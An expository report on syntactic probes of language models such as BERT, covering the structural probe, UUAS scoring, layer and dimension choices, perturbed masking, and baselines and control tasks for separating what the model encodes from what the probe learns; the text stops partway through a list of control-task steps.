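# Whether syntactic probes show what language models encode and use

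## What a probe result is taken to show

A syntactic probe is a small trained model that tries to recover the grammatical structure of a sentence from the numbers that a language model computes while processing it. Language models learn from raw text without having grammar programmed into them, and the numbers inside them have no obvious meaning. Probes are one way to find out whether something like grammar has formed there. A typical experiment produces a score. For example, a probe might find 80% of the grammatical links in a set of test sentences. Researchers disagree about whether such a score reflects the language model or the probe, and whether the language model uses the structure that the probe found.

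### Dependency trees

A dependency tree links every word in a sentence except one, the root, to the word it depends on. In "The keys near the cabinet rust", the root is the verb "rust". "Keys" depends on "rust" because it is the subject, and "cabinet" depends on "keys" because it helps to pick out which keys. The first "the" depends on "keys", and "near" and the second "the" depend on "cabinet". This tree follows Universal Dependencies, while the older Stanford Dependencies would attach "near" to "keys" and "cabinet" to "near". A probe trained on one scheme therefore has a slightly different target from a probe trained on the other.

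The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. "Keys" and "rust" are one link apart, although three words stand between them in the sentence. "Cabinet" and "rust" are next to each other in the sentence but two links apart in the tree. English verbs agree with their subjects, so the plural "keys" takes "rust", whereas agreement with the nearest noun would give "rusts". "Cabinet" is an attractor, a noun near the verb that is not its subject and differs from the subject in number. Sentences with attractors are useful because the noun closest to the verb in word order is not the closest in the tree.

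### Hidden states and BERT

A language model assigns probabilities to words in context. It processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new vector (a list of numbers) for every word, using the vectors from the layer below. A word's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. Hidden states depend on context, so "cabinet" in the example sentence gets a different hidden state from "cabinet" in a report on a government reshuffle.

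Most of the classic probing experiments use BERT, which Google released in 2018. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) studies a version with 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector. The six words of the example therefore produce 72 hidden states and 55,296 numbers, none of which is labelled "subject". (Models split rarer words into pieces, which the researcher has to combine to get one vector per word.) BERT's training blanks out some of the words in a text and adjusts the model until it predicts them well from the words on both sides. If the blank falls on the last word of "The keys near the cabinet rust", identifying the subject would help the model predict it. But the training data contains no syntax trees, and the training never checks whether the model has built one.

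Left-to-right models, such as those of the GPT family, learn to predict the next word from the preceding words only, so their hidden state for "keys" depends only on "The keys". When a probe tests for the link between "keys" and "rust", only the hidden state for "rust" can reflect both words, whereas in BERT both hidden states can. A lower probe score for a left-to-right model may therefore result from the words available to the model at each position, and comparisons between the two kinds of model need care. The BERT experiments date mostly from 2019 to 2023, and left-to-right models now dominate current practice.

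### What a probe is

Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* gives the general recipe. A researcher takes a model already trained on its own task, runs it on sentences with linguistic annotation, and stores the hidden states from one layer. The researcher then leaves the language model unchanged and trains a second, small model, called the probe, to predict the annotation from those hidden states. The probe's accuracy is measured on sentences not used to train it.

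Lasri and colleagues used a simple probe for grammatical number. It multiplies each of the 768 numbers in a word's hidden state by a weight, adds a constant, and turns the sum into a probability that the word is singular, so it has 769 adjustable numbers. Recovering a whole tree is harder. The best-known method is the structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning published in 2019. It applies a linear transformation to the hidden states and reads the tree distance between two words from the squared distance between their transformed states. The usual score is UUAS (undirected unlabelled attachment score), the share of true tree links that the probe recovers. A probe that gets four of the five links in the example right scores 0.8, even if it misses the link between "keys" and "rust", which is the one that matters for agreement.

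A probe of this kind is hard to distinguish from a parser, a program that assigns trees to sentences. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, attribute the difference to the researcher's intent. Where the trees come from matters a great deal to someone who trains a probe to learn about the language model, but not to someone who builds a parser and just wants good trees.

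### Structural and behavioural analysis

Probing is a kind of structural analysis, the study of a model's internal states, whereas behavioural analysis is the study of its outputs on chosen inputs. A behavioural test of the example sentence would hide the verb and check whether the model gives "rust" a higher probability than "rusts". The two versions of the sentence form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in one respect and only one is grammatical.

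Behavioural tests and structural analysis have complementary strengths. In their 2020 tutorial, *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP*, Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick credited behavioural tests with being agnostic about theory, since a model may represent grammar in any way as long as it gets the answers right. But they objected that such tests give little insight into how the model solved the task or why it failed. A model that made every verb agree with the first noun would choose "rust" in the example without having any tree. Structural analysis examines the model's internals, but the ordinary probing experiment does not involve the model's output, so it measures only a correlation between hidden states and trees.

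This report's question grew out of both lines of work. Millière (2024) recounts in *Language Models as Models of Language* that Tal Linzen and colleagues showed in 2016 that an older type of language model made more agreement errors as the number of attractors increased, and that Kristina Gulordava and colleagues found in 2018 that similar models handled agreement well even in sentences that were grammatical but meaningless. In 2019, Yoav Goldberg reported that BERT's agreement was nearly perfect, and Hewitt and Manning recovered trees from its hidden states. It was easy to assume that the trees explained the agreement.

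Hewitt's 2019 blog post on the structural probe, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, separates observational from constructive evidence. An observational study, such as the agreement test Hewitt gives as an example, evaluates a model on the task it learned, often with handmade inputs. A constructive study specifies a family of functions by which the model might encode a phenomenon, then uses labelled data to choose the one that best recovers it. For the structural probe, these functions are linear transformations of the hidden states. If the model does encode syntax this way, the chosen function is both evidence of that and a tool for extracting trees.

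A constructive study does not answer the original question of whether the model has learned the phenomenon. It answers only a proxy, which Hewitt phrases as "does my model encode X phenomenon in a manner extractable by my probe?" This limits what one can conclude from a probe's failure as much as from its success. If the structural probe fails, training has found no linear transformation that makes squared distances match tree distances, but the hidden states might still hold the tree in some other form.

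Hewitt also tried the probe on four sentences with a growing number of plural attractors between a singular subject and its verb. The predicted trees contained clear errors, such as "the" attached to a verb, but they kept the subject close to its verb. Hewitt warned that this is a different question from how the model gets agreement right, because the model had already read the correct verb form, which an agreement test would withhold. The probe predicted largely the same trees when the verb had the wrong number.

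Terms vary from paper to paper. Lasri and colleagues call training a classifier on hidden states "diagnostic probing" and testing a model's output "behavioral probing", so readers cannot tell from the word "probing" alone which kind of evidence a paper offers. "Observational" is even more ambiguous. Hewitt uses it for behavioural tests, while Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, apply it to any study that does not intervene in the model, including probing studies.

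### Recoverable, supplied by the model, used

A high probe score tempts people into three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- The tree is recoverable. Some probe can predict it from the hidden states.
- The model supplies the tree. The structure is there in the hidden states, and the probe did not work it out for itself from its labelled examples.
- The model uses the tree. Whatever encodes it in the hidden states makes a difference to the model's output.

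*Schrödinger's Tree* (2021), a survey of syntax in neural language models, makes the same distinctions among properties the probe learns, properties that occur in the representations, and properties the model uses.

The experiment measures whether a probe can recover the structure, which can be easy even if the model doesn't encode it. A good parser can work out the tree of "The keys near the cabinet rust" from the six words alone. Hidden states generally preserve which words the sentence contained, so a powerful enough probe could use them to parse the sentence from scratch. Hewitt and Percy Liang raised the worry in 2019 that high accuracy may mean either that the representation encodes the structure or that the probe has learned the task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) takes up this worry, and *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural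 Language Models* (2021) treats it as the main reason why probes are harder to interpret than behavioural tests.

BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence, so they cannot hold more information about the tree than the sentence does. But the model can arrange that information so that a simple function can extract it, whereas extracting it from the words alone would require a parser. Crediting the model with the tree is therefore a claim about ease of extraction, and supporting it requires a comparison, such as the same probe trained on vectors that carry no context.

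Showing that a model encodes syntax does not show that the model uses it. A model might encode the tree perfectly but choose its verb in some other way, with the tree as a by-product of other calculations. Millière lists this possibility and the overpowerful probe as the two rival explanations that a researcher has to rule out before inferring competence from a probe score. More probing cannot rule it out, so researchers have to intervene by changing the hidden states and checking whether the output changes. The field still separates the two questions. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) describes probing as examining how far models encode syntactic knowledge, and causal analysis as looking for the mechanisms that influence their behaviour.

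Whether a model uses a property also depends on the task. The link between "keys" and "rust" might affect the model's choice of verb form but not its prediction of the next sentence. Lasri and colleagues therefore start with a task that requires the property, then alter the hidden states.

### "BERT knows syntax"

Papers often make claims about supply and use through their choice of verb, without arguing for them. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell collected examples of how later papers cited probing work. One 2020 paper credited the training of BERT and similar models with "great abilities to capture dependency between words and syntactic structures". Another, *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019), by Paul Soulos and colleagues, described impressive degrees of syntactic structure in such models' encodings, though it also warns that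 probing reveals little about whether a model uses the information. The probing papers they cited made more cautious claims. The introduction to *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) still states that models' activations "explicitly represent the syntactic structures long theorized by linguists", although the paper's purpose is to test the limits of structural probes.

A probe score measures whether syntax can be recovered from a model's representations. An author who writes "BERT knows syntax" on the strength of that score also claims that BERT, and not the probe, supplied the syntax tree. Most readers will take "knows" to mean that BERT uses this knowledge when it fills in a verb. An author who means only that BERT encodes syntax should say so.

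Describing what a probe recovers as "syntax" also overstates the result. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that the usual tree probes recover links without direction or label. Such a probe may connect "keys" and "rust" without identifying which depends on which, or that the relation is that of a subject. By their formulas, six words allow 1,296 trees without directions or labels, and about 470 billion with directions and the 36 relation labels of Universal Dependencies. The evidence supports a narrower claim, such as that a linear probe trained on a named treebank recovers a given share of undirected links from a given layer of BERT.

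### Sufficient and necessary

Inferring what a model uses from probe scores relies on one or both of two assumptions. The first is that the model uses every property that a probe recovers, which would make probe success sufficient for use. An author who infers from a high score that the model uses a property relies on this assumption. The second is that a probe recovers every property that the model uses, which would make probe success necessary for use. An author needs this assumption to conclude from a low score that the model does not use the property.

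Belinkov quotes work from 2017 and 2018 that took low probe accuracy to mean that a hidden state does not represent the information, and notes the common belief that a linear probe, at least, reveals features that the model uses. Both claims are general, so a single clear exception is enough to refute either.

| | The model uses the property | The model does not use the property |
|---|---|---|
| The probe recovers it | fits both conditionals | counterexample to "sufficient" |
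| The probe does not recover it | counterexample to "necessary" | fits both conditionals |

A probe can recover a property that makes no difference to a model's output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained models on data in which every example had the same value for some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still recover it from the trained models, and much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. A successful probe is therefore not, in general, sufficient evidence that a model uses the property. Testing whether a language model uses a dependency tree requires an intervention. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) carried one out, and their results suggest that some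 BERT-based models do use a representation resembling tree distance when they make predictions. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, found across 32 models that syntactic probe scores did not predict syntactic behaviour, but the lack of a correlation across models does not show that any particular model makes no use of its tree.

Probe success is also not necessary for a model to use a property, because the output can depend on one that the probe misses. Suppose a model marked a plural subject by giving two numbers in a hidden state the same sign, and a singular subject by giving them opposite signs. A linear probe on these two numbers could classify at most three of the four sign combinations correctly. But a language model's layers are nonlinear, so a later layer could distinguish the two cases and use the difference to select the verb.

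Both conditionals treat success as yes or no, but a probe returns a score, so anyone testing them has to decide in advance what score counts as success. Lasri and colleagues write that extractability is "a necessary, but not sufficient, condition" for use, and they are right, because a model cannot act on information that its hidden states lack. But they mean that some function can extract the information. A researcher's probe is only one function from one family, so its failure does not show that every other function would fail too.

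## Training a probe to recover parse trees

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed the structural probe as a strict test, in which a single linear transformation has to work for every sentence. They expected a deep neural network to parse more accurately from the same hidden states, but using one would test a less specific claim about how those states encode the tree.

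### The corpus, the matrix and the loss

Training a probe requires sentences whose parse trees are already known. Hewitt and Manning took theirs from the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank, a hand-parsed corpus, and represented the trees as Stanford Dependencies. Researchers usually train on its sections 2 to 21, use section 22 to choose settings, and keep section 23 for the final test. Agarwal and colleagues instead ran an automatic parser over the Penn Treebank to get Universal Dependencies, so some of the links their probes learned to predict are presumably parser errors.

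When the language model splits a word into pieces, Hewitt and Manning average the vectors of the pieces. Training changes only B, the matrix of the linear transformation. For the 12-layer BERT, B has 768 columns and up to 768 rows. With all 768 rows, it contains 589,824 adjustable numbers, far more than the 769 in the probe for grammatical number.

The probe predicts the tree distance between words i and j from their hidden states hᵢ and hⱼ:

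predicted distance(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

In words, subtract one hidden state from the other, multiply the difference by B, and add up the squares of the resulting numbers. Training looks for the B that brings these predictions closest to the true distances. For a sentence of n words, the loss to minimise is

loss = (1/n²) × Σ |tree distance(i, j) − predicted distance(i, j)|

where the sum runs over all pairs of words. Longer sentences have more pairs, and dividing by n² stops them from dominating the training. Hewitt and Manning started from a learning rate of 0.001, used batches of 20 sentences, and went through the training data at most 40 times. Whenever the loss on the development sentences failed to reach a new low, they cut the learning rate to a tenth.

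Because the sum includes every pair of words, the probe has to get the distances right even between words that aren't directly linked. In "The keys near the cabinet rust", it has to place "keys" one link from "rust" and "near" three links from "rust".

### Why the probe squares the distance

Dropping the two determiners from the example leaves four words whose tree is a chain: "rust" links to "keys", "keys" to "cabinet", and "cabinet" to "near". Suppose that multiplying by B gives each word three numbers:

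- rust = (0, 0, 0)
- keys = (1, 0, 0)
- cabinet = (1, 1, 0)
- near = (1, 1, 1)

"Near" differs from "rust" by 1 in all three positions, so their squared distance is 3, the number of links between them. "Cabinet" differs from "rust" by 1 in two positions and is two links away. The other four pairs also match. Unsquared distances would not match, since "cabinet" and "rust" are two links apart but their unsquared distance is √2, or about 1.41.

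Plain distances would also work for this chain, with its four words at 0, 1, 2 and 3 along a line. They fail when a tree branches. Once "the" is back in front of "keys", the words "the", "rust" and "cabinet" are each one link from "keys" and two links from each other. For plain distances to match, "keys" must lie halfway between "rust" and "cabinet", and also halfway between "rust" and "the". But then "cabinet" and "the" occupy the same point, when they should be 2 apart. With squared distances, it is enough to add a fourth coordinate that is 1 for "the" and 0 for every other word. "The" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), and all the squared distances match the tree.

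Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better in practice but left the reason open. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019), Coenen, Reif and colleagues gave a mathematical reason. They proved that squared distances can reproduce any tree of n words exactly in n − 1 dimensions. Their proof places the root at the origin and every other word one unit away from the word it depends on, with each step at right angles to all the others. Two words separated by m links in the tree are then m perpendicular unit steps apart, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between them is m. They also proved that if distances are raised to any power below 2 instead of squared, some tree has no exact arrangement. For powers above 2, an exact arrangement always exists, but Coenen and colleagues knew of no simple way to describe it.

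In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. If each dependent is placed one unit from its head in a random direction, the squared distances between words therefore nearly match their distances in the parse tree. A network could build such an arrangement from local information alone.

The proof shows that this encoding is possible and simple, but not that BERT uses it. In an exact encoding, every link would have a squared length of 1. When Coenen and colleagues applied a trained structural probe to the 24-layer version of BERT, the average squared length of a link ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation.

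### From distances to a tree and a score

The probe outputs a distance for every pair of words, and a standard algorithm turns these distances into a tree. It links the closest pair, then the next closest, skipping any link that would close a loop, until all the words are connected. The result is the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Only the order of the distances matters, so squaring them does not change the tree.

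Suppose now that the probe gets two of the six distances wrong:

| Pair | Links apart in the true tree | Distance the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| keys, rust | 1 | 1.2 |
| cabinet, rust | 2 | 0.8 |
| keys, cabinet | 1 | 1 |
| near, cabinet | 1 | 1 |
| near, keys | 2 | 2 |
| near, rust | 3 | 3 |

The algorithm first links "cabinet" to "rust", at 0.8, and then links "keys" and "near" to "cabinet". All four words are now connected, so it stops before reaching the link between "keys" and "rust". The predicted tree contains two of the three true links, which gives a UUAS of 2/3, but it attaches the verb to the attractor. A rule that links each word to the next would find only one true link, between "near" and "cabinet", and score 1/3.

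UUAS depends only on the tree, so Hewitt and Manning added a second measure that uses all the distances. For each word, they computed the Spearman correlation between its true and predicted distances to the other words. This correlation compares only the order of the distances. From nearest to farthest from "rust", the true order is "keys", "cabinet", "near" and the predicted order is "cabinet", "keys", "near", so the correlation is 0.5. They averaged these correlations over sentences of the same length, then averaged the results over lengths from 5 to 50 words.

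Neither measure shows which word of a linked pair depends on the other. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a second probe to predict each word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. In each link, the deeper word is the dependent. The depth probe has its own matrix, B, and uses the squared length of a word's transformed hidden state, ‖Bh‖², instead of a distance. The four points in the example happen to satisfy both probes, since their squared lengths are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the depths of "rust", "keys", "cabinet" and "near".

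However, the two probes are trained separately, so their outputs can conflict. Suppose the distance probe makes the error in the table and the depth probe makes none. "Cabinet" is then linked to both "rust" and "keys" and is deeper than either, so it would depend on both words, while "keys" would depend on none.

### The 2019 results

Hewitt and Manning tested two sizes of BERT and an older model, ELMo, which reads a sentence once in each direction. They chose baselines that carry information useful for parsing but cannot parse by themselves. One baseline links neighbouring words. Another uses the vectors from ELMo's bottom layer, which depend on a word's spelling but not its context. A third replaces each of these vectors with a weighted average over the whole sentence, halving the weight with every word of distance. The last passes the context-free vectors through a network layer like ELMo's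 but with random, untrained weights.

| Hidden states | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring words linked | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo, no context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Weighted average | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Untrained network | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
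| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The score of 82.5% looks less impressive next to the baselines. Linking each word to the next finds almost half the links in English newspaper text, and a probe on an untrained network scores about 60%. The remaining 23 points are the evidence that BERT's training contributed something. Hewitt and Manning found that the untrained network's trees were mostly simple departures from a chain of neighbouring words, whereas the trees from BERT and ELMo followed the true structure much more closely.

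Using word vectors without any context, a probe identifies the root in 54.3% of sentences, presumably because the root is usually a verb and the word alone often shows that it is a verb. A root accuracy of 90% should therefore be compared with 54.3% rather than with zero.

### What a single UUAS hides

UUAS weights all links equally, and many of them are easy to recover. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, computed the score separately for about 40 grammatical relations. The best-recovered relations included fixed multiword expressions and passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was sold". The worst included adverbial clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", where the link runs from "burned" to "forgot". Frequency does not explain the difference, because adverbial clauses are about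 as common in the corpus as passive auxiliaries. Objects were recovered better than subjects, so the subject relation, which matters for English verb agreement, is not among the easiest.

Two factors predicted most of the variation in recovery. Links between distant words were harder to recover, though recovery dropped steeply only over the first few words of separation and changed little after that. Relations were also harder to recover when their head words were more varied, as measured by how widely those words' vectors spread. The pattern held for five models, from BERT-base to GPT-J, a left-to-right model with 6 billion parameters.

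The error in the worked example is typical. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* tested probes for BERT-large, Llama-2 and Mistral on 80,000 artificial sentences, many of them built like "The mouse by the cat moves". The probes often linked the verb to the noun beside it instead of to its subject. They did worse when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, which suggests that the form of the verb had helped them when the nouns differed. Distance also lowered accuracy, even without a second noun. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", three words between subject and verb were enough to lower it by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results are stronger evidence than the four sentences in Hewitt's blog post, where the predicted trees kept subject and verb together past several attractors.

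A study of agreement should therefore report how often the probe recovers the subject-verb link, and report this separately for sentences with attractors.

### Choosing a layer

Each structural probe uses a single layer, so researchers usually train one for every layer and compare the scores. In BERT, scores rise from the lowest layers, peak somewhere past the middle, and then fall. Hewitt and Manning got their best results from layer 7 of 12 in BERT-base and from layer 15 or 16 of 24 in BERT-large, depending on the measure. Layer 15 had the higher UUAS, while layer 16 did better on the other three measures.

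More recent work finds similar curves in other models, but with earlier peaks. Among the 32 models that Agarwal and colleagues tested in 2025, the best layer was usually in the first half. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports that UUAS rises, plateaus in the middle layers and then declines moderately for all 13 of its probes, with peaks between 56% and 67%. These peaks are well below BERT's 82.5%, but the probes were trained on web text annotated with Universal Dependencies, so the gap does not show that the models encode less syntax.

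Copying a layer number from an earlier paper is risky because models differ in depth. Layer 16 is the midpoint of a 32-layer model but two thirds of the way up BERT-large. A layer number can also be ambiguous within one model, because each layer updates the hidden states in two steps. Vigneaux and colleagues trained probes after both steps, which gave them 26 measuring points in the 12-layer BERT-base, including those at the input.

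The choice of layer can also inflate the result. Picking the best of 24 layers by test score and then reporting that score favours layers that happen to score well by chance on the test sentences. The development set is meant for choosing the layer. Agarwal and colleagues selected layers by test score, but the bias matters little for their main result because they then applied the probes to a different set of sentences.

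Probes may recover different parts of the tree best at different layers. In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) trained a probe at each layer of BERT on a weighted average of all the layers up to that one, and measured how much each added layer improved UUAS. Links inside phrases, such as the one between "the" and "keys", appeared in lower layers than links between the main verb and its direct dependents, such as the one between "rust" and "keys". In GPT-2, a left-to-right model, both kinds appeared at about the same depth. Someya and colleagues used only single-clause sentences, so the finding may not extend to embedded clauses, where probes are least accurate. Still, someone studying agreement in BERT should choose the layer by its score for subject–verb links rather than its overall UUAS.

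### Choosing the number of dimensions

The number of rows in B, its maximum rank, limits how many dimensions the probe can use. Hewitt and Manning used a square matrix for their main results and then tried smaller ones. Using more than 64 or 128 rows did not improve results for any of the three models. For BERT-base, using 64 rows reduces the probe's parameters from 589,824 to 49,152, which leaves it less capacity to learn the task by itself.

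The theorem of Coenen and colleagues implies that 64 dimensions are enough to represent the tree of a sentence of up to 65 words exactly, and nearly all the sentences in question are shorter than that. This is consistent with the plateau but does not fully explain it, because the probe has to use the same matrix for every sentence. In current work, Vigneaux and colleagues use 64 dimensions and Agarwal and colleagues use 256.

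The orthogonal probe lets training reduce the number of dimensions the probe uses. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, split the structural probe's matrix B into a rotation of the hidden states and a list of weights, one for each rotated dimension. Some combination of rotation and weights gives the same distances as any matrix B, so the new probe can express exactly what the old one can. The weights also show which dimensions matter, and most shrank to almost zero during training. On BERT-large, the probe reached a distance correlation of 0.842 with 189 of the 1,024 dimensions, against 0.843 for the ordinary structural probe. For depth, a single dimension gave a correlation of 0.822 when training included a penalty that pushed more weights to zero.

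Limisiewicz and Mareček also trained both probes on random trees, which the hidden states cannot encode, to measure how much the probes memorise. The correlation with the random depths was 0.206 for the structural probe and 0.136 for the orthogonal probe. The difference was smaller for distances, at 0.242 for the structural probe and 0.220 for the orthogonal one. The orthogonal probe is therefore somewhat more selective and loses almost no accuracy. By sharing one rotation between several tasks, they also found that the dimensions for syntax and those for word meaning did not overlap, which the structural probe could not show.

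### Choosing what to train for

The structural probe's main score can change while its loss stays the same. The loss penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, but only some of these errors change the spanning tree. In the table of six distances above, the errors add up to 1.4, of which 1.2 comes from the distance between "cabinet" and "rust". If the probe had put those two words 3.2 apart instead of 0.8, the total error would have been the same, but the spanning tree would have been correct.

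*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) kept the matrix but replaced the loss with the structured perceptron loss from the parsing literature. This loss is the total predicted length of the true tree minus that of the minimum spanning tree. With the distances in the table, it is 3.2 − 2.8 = 0.4. If "cabinet" and "rust" are 3.2 apart, the true tree is the shortest one and the loss is zero. A probe trained this way only has to make linked words nearer than unlinked ones and need not learn how far apart the unlinked ones are.

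On multilingual BERT, the perceptron probe had a higher UUAS than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, including English, where it led by 11.1 points. The structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues recomputed the distances from each probe's predicted tree, the average difference almost vanished. They tentatively recommended UUAS, which researchers understand better, and asked anyone who proposes a new measure to justify it. They tested only the final layer, and structural probes usually perform better in earlier layers, so the 11.1-point gap may not hold for the middle layers.

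A reviewer of the perceptron probe paper objected that the perceptron loss builds the idea of a tree into training, so the probe can no longer discover trees by itself. The researchers replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, converted into distances. This reply is fair about the training data, but the two probes support different conclusions. A high UUAS from the perceptron probe shows that a linear transformation can separate linked from unlinked words. Only the structural probe tests whether the distances between words across the whole sentence match those in the tree.

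Other probes change the target as well as the loss:

- The head-word probe of Agarwal and colleagues chooses, for each word, the word it depends on. It therefore predicts the direction of links, and its score, the unlabelled attachment score, counts a link as correct only if the direction is right. Models that did well with this probe also tended to do well with the structural probe.
- The polar probe, from *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024), reads the existence of a link from distance and its direction and type from an angle. It can therefore show which noun is the subject in "The cat chases the mouse".
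- Constituency probes recover nested phrases instead of links between words. Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, trained linear classifiers to predict the smallest phrase that contains two neighbouring words and how deep it lies in the tree, and rebuilt the whole tree from these predictions. For RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the trees had an F1 score of 82.6% (F1 combines the share of true phrases found with the share of predicted phrases that are true). A version of BERT with random weights got 51.4%.

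Scores from different probes in this family are not comparable. An F1 of 82.6% for phrases and a UUAS of 82.5% for links have different baselines, and scores with the same label can come from different treebanks. *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) extends the structural probe from syntax to speech sounds and word meanings, and tracks all three as models train.

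### Perturbed masking

All these probes learn from labelled trees, so some of what they recover may come from the labels. In *Perturbed Masking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid this problem by not training a probe. Their method measures how much each word affects BERT's representation of every other word. To find the impact of "keys" on "rust", they hide "rust" and record the hidden state at its position. Then they hide "keys" as well and record the hidden state at the same position. The impact is the distance between the two vectors. They repeat this for every ordered pair of words, and a parsing algorithm builds a tree from the resulting table of impacts.

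For dependency trees, Wu and colleagues' method reached an undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS) of 52.1% on 1,000 sentences annotated with Universal Dependencies, compared with 39.9% for a baseline that links each word to the next. The gap narrowed when the direction of each link also had to be correct, with scores of 41.7% and 35.0%. Both the method and the baseline were given the correct root of each sentence. Wu and colleagues concluded that most of the dependencies they recovered were simple and local.

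To find phrases, the method split each sentence at the point where words had a high impact on others in the same part and a low impact on those in the other part, then split each part in the same way. The natural baseline in English is a right-branching tree, which separates the first word from the rest, then the second word from what remains, and so on. On 7,422 short sentences, the method had an F1 of 58.0, compared with 56.7 for the right-branching tree. On the standard test set, the method had an F1 of 42.1 and the baseline 39.8. The advantage came mainly from noun phrases, where the method found 44.6% and the baseline 25.0%. The baseline did better on verb phrases and whole clauses.

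Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022) re-examined these phrase results in *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence* and judged them inconclusive. They replaced BERT's vectors with random ones and still got an F1 of 51.6 on the short sentences and 29.7 on the standard test set. Much of the original score therefore came from the splitting algorithm, which produces a tree from any input. The trees from BERT were also closer to right-branching trees than to the correct ones, with an F1 of 78.6 against 58.0 on the short sentences. The impact between neighbouring words should have been low where a major phrase boundary separates them, but it showed no such pattern.

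BERT's vectors beat random ones by 6 points on the short sentences and 12 on the standard test set, but this put the method only slightly above a baseline that ignores the words. The criticism applies to the phrase results and doesn't affect the 12-point gain in UUAS on dependency trees. But it shows that even a method without trained parameters can get its score from something other than the language model. Niu and colleagues went back to a trained probe and measured how much worse it did without BERT's vectors.

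## Separating what the model knows from what the probe learns

A powerful probe may do the parsing itself, using the hidden states only as a record of the words. It can learn to parse from the 39,832 parsed sentences in the Penn Treebank's training set. Hewitt compares this with a camera in his blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*. A neural network can learn to label a camera's photographs, but that doesn't show that the camera has learned to classify images.

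The main danger is that the probe memorises individual words. Suppose a model's hidden states separate verbs from other words but do not separate nouns from adjectives. If each word can also be identified from its hidden state, a probe can memorise that "cabinet" is a noun and "rusty" an adjective, and score as if the model distinguished the two classes. Testing on new sentences does not expose the problem, because most of their words also occur in the training data.

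A held-out test set is enough to catch some memorisation by probes. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 of 1,272 probes ranked the right answer in their top ten for at least 95% of the training examples. On test examples, 426 of those 591 ranked it in their top ten less than 10% of the time.

### What the baselines rule out

A baseline is the score that the same kind of probe gets from vectors that lack whatever the researcher wants to credit to the model. Uncontextualised vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence, show how well a probe can score from word identity alone. That score is often high. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, looked up English test items in a dictionary of labels from the training data. This gave the right part of speech for 86% of items and the right dependency label, such as "subject", for 68%. If hidden states score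 no better than uncontextualised vectors, the experiment gives no evidence that context has contributed anything.

An untrained model, with random weights, also mixes in information from the surrounding words, but not in a way it learned from text. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses such a model as a baseline for dependency edge prediction, in which a probe picks the word that each word depends on. A bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their hidden states through a matrix, was 89.7% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 79.9% accurate on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. About ten points therefore depend on what ELMo learned about context.

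*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* reports that, for recent large models, structural probes recover syntactic links far better than either a linear baseline or the raw activations. The improvement over raw activations does not show whether the probe's trained matrix found the syntactic tree in the activations or learned it from the labels.

Both baselines change the vectors and keep the probe the same, so neither shows what the probe can do by itself. A powerful probe can also hide real differences between vectors. In part-of-speech tagging, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.1% on vectors from the untrained network and 97.0% on vectors from ELMo's second layer. These scores alone would suggest that the second layer contains nothing learned about parts of speech.

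### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. For part-of-speech tagging, the procedure has four steps:

1. Give each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawing from the 45 real tags in proportion to their frequency.
2. Label every occurrence of the word with its random tag, whatever the context. "Rust" might become a preposition both in "the keys rust" and in "the rust spread".
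3. Train a new probe of the same design on these labels and the same hidden states.
4. Subtract its accuracy on held-out sentences from the accuracy of the probe trained on the real tags.

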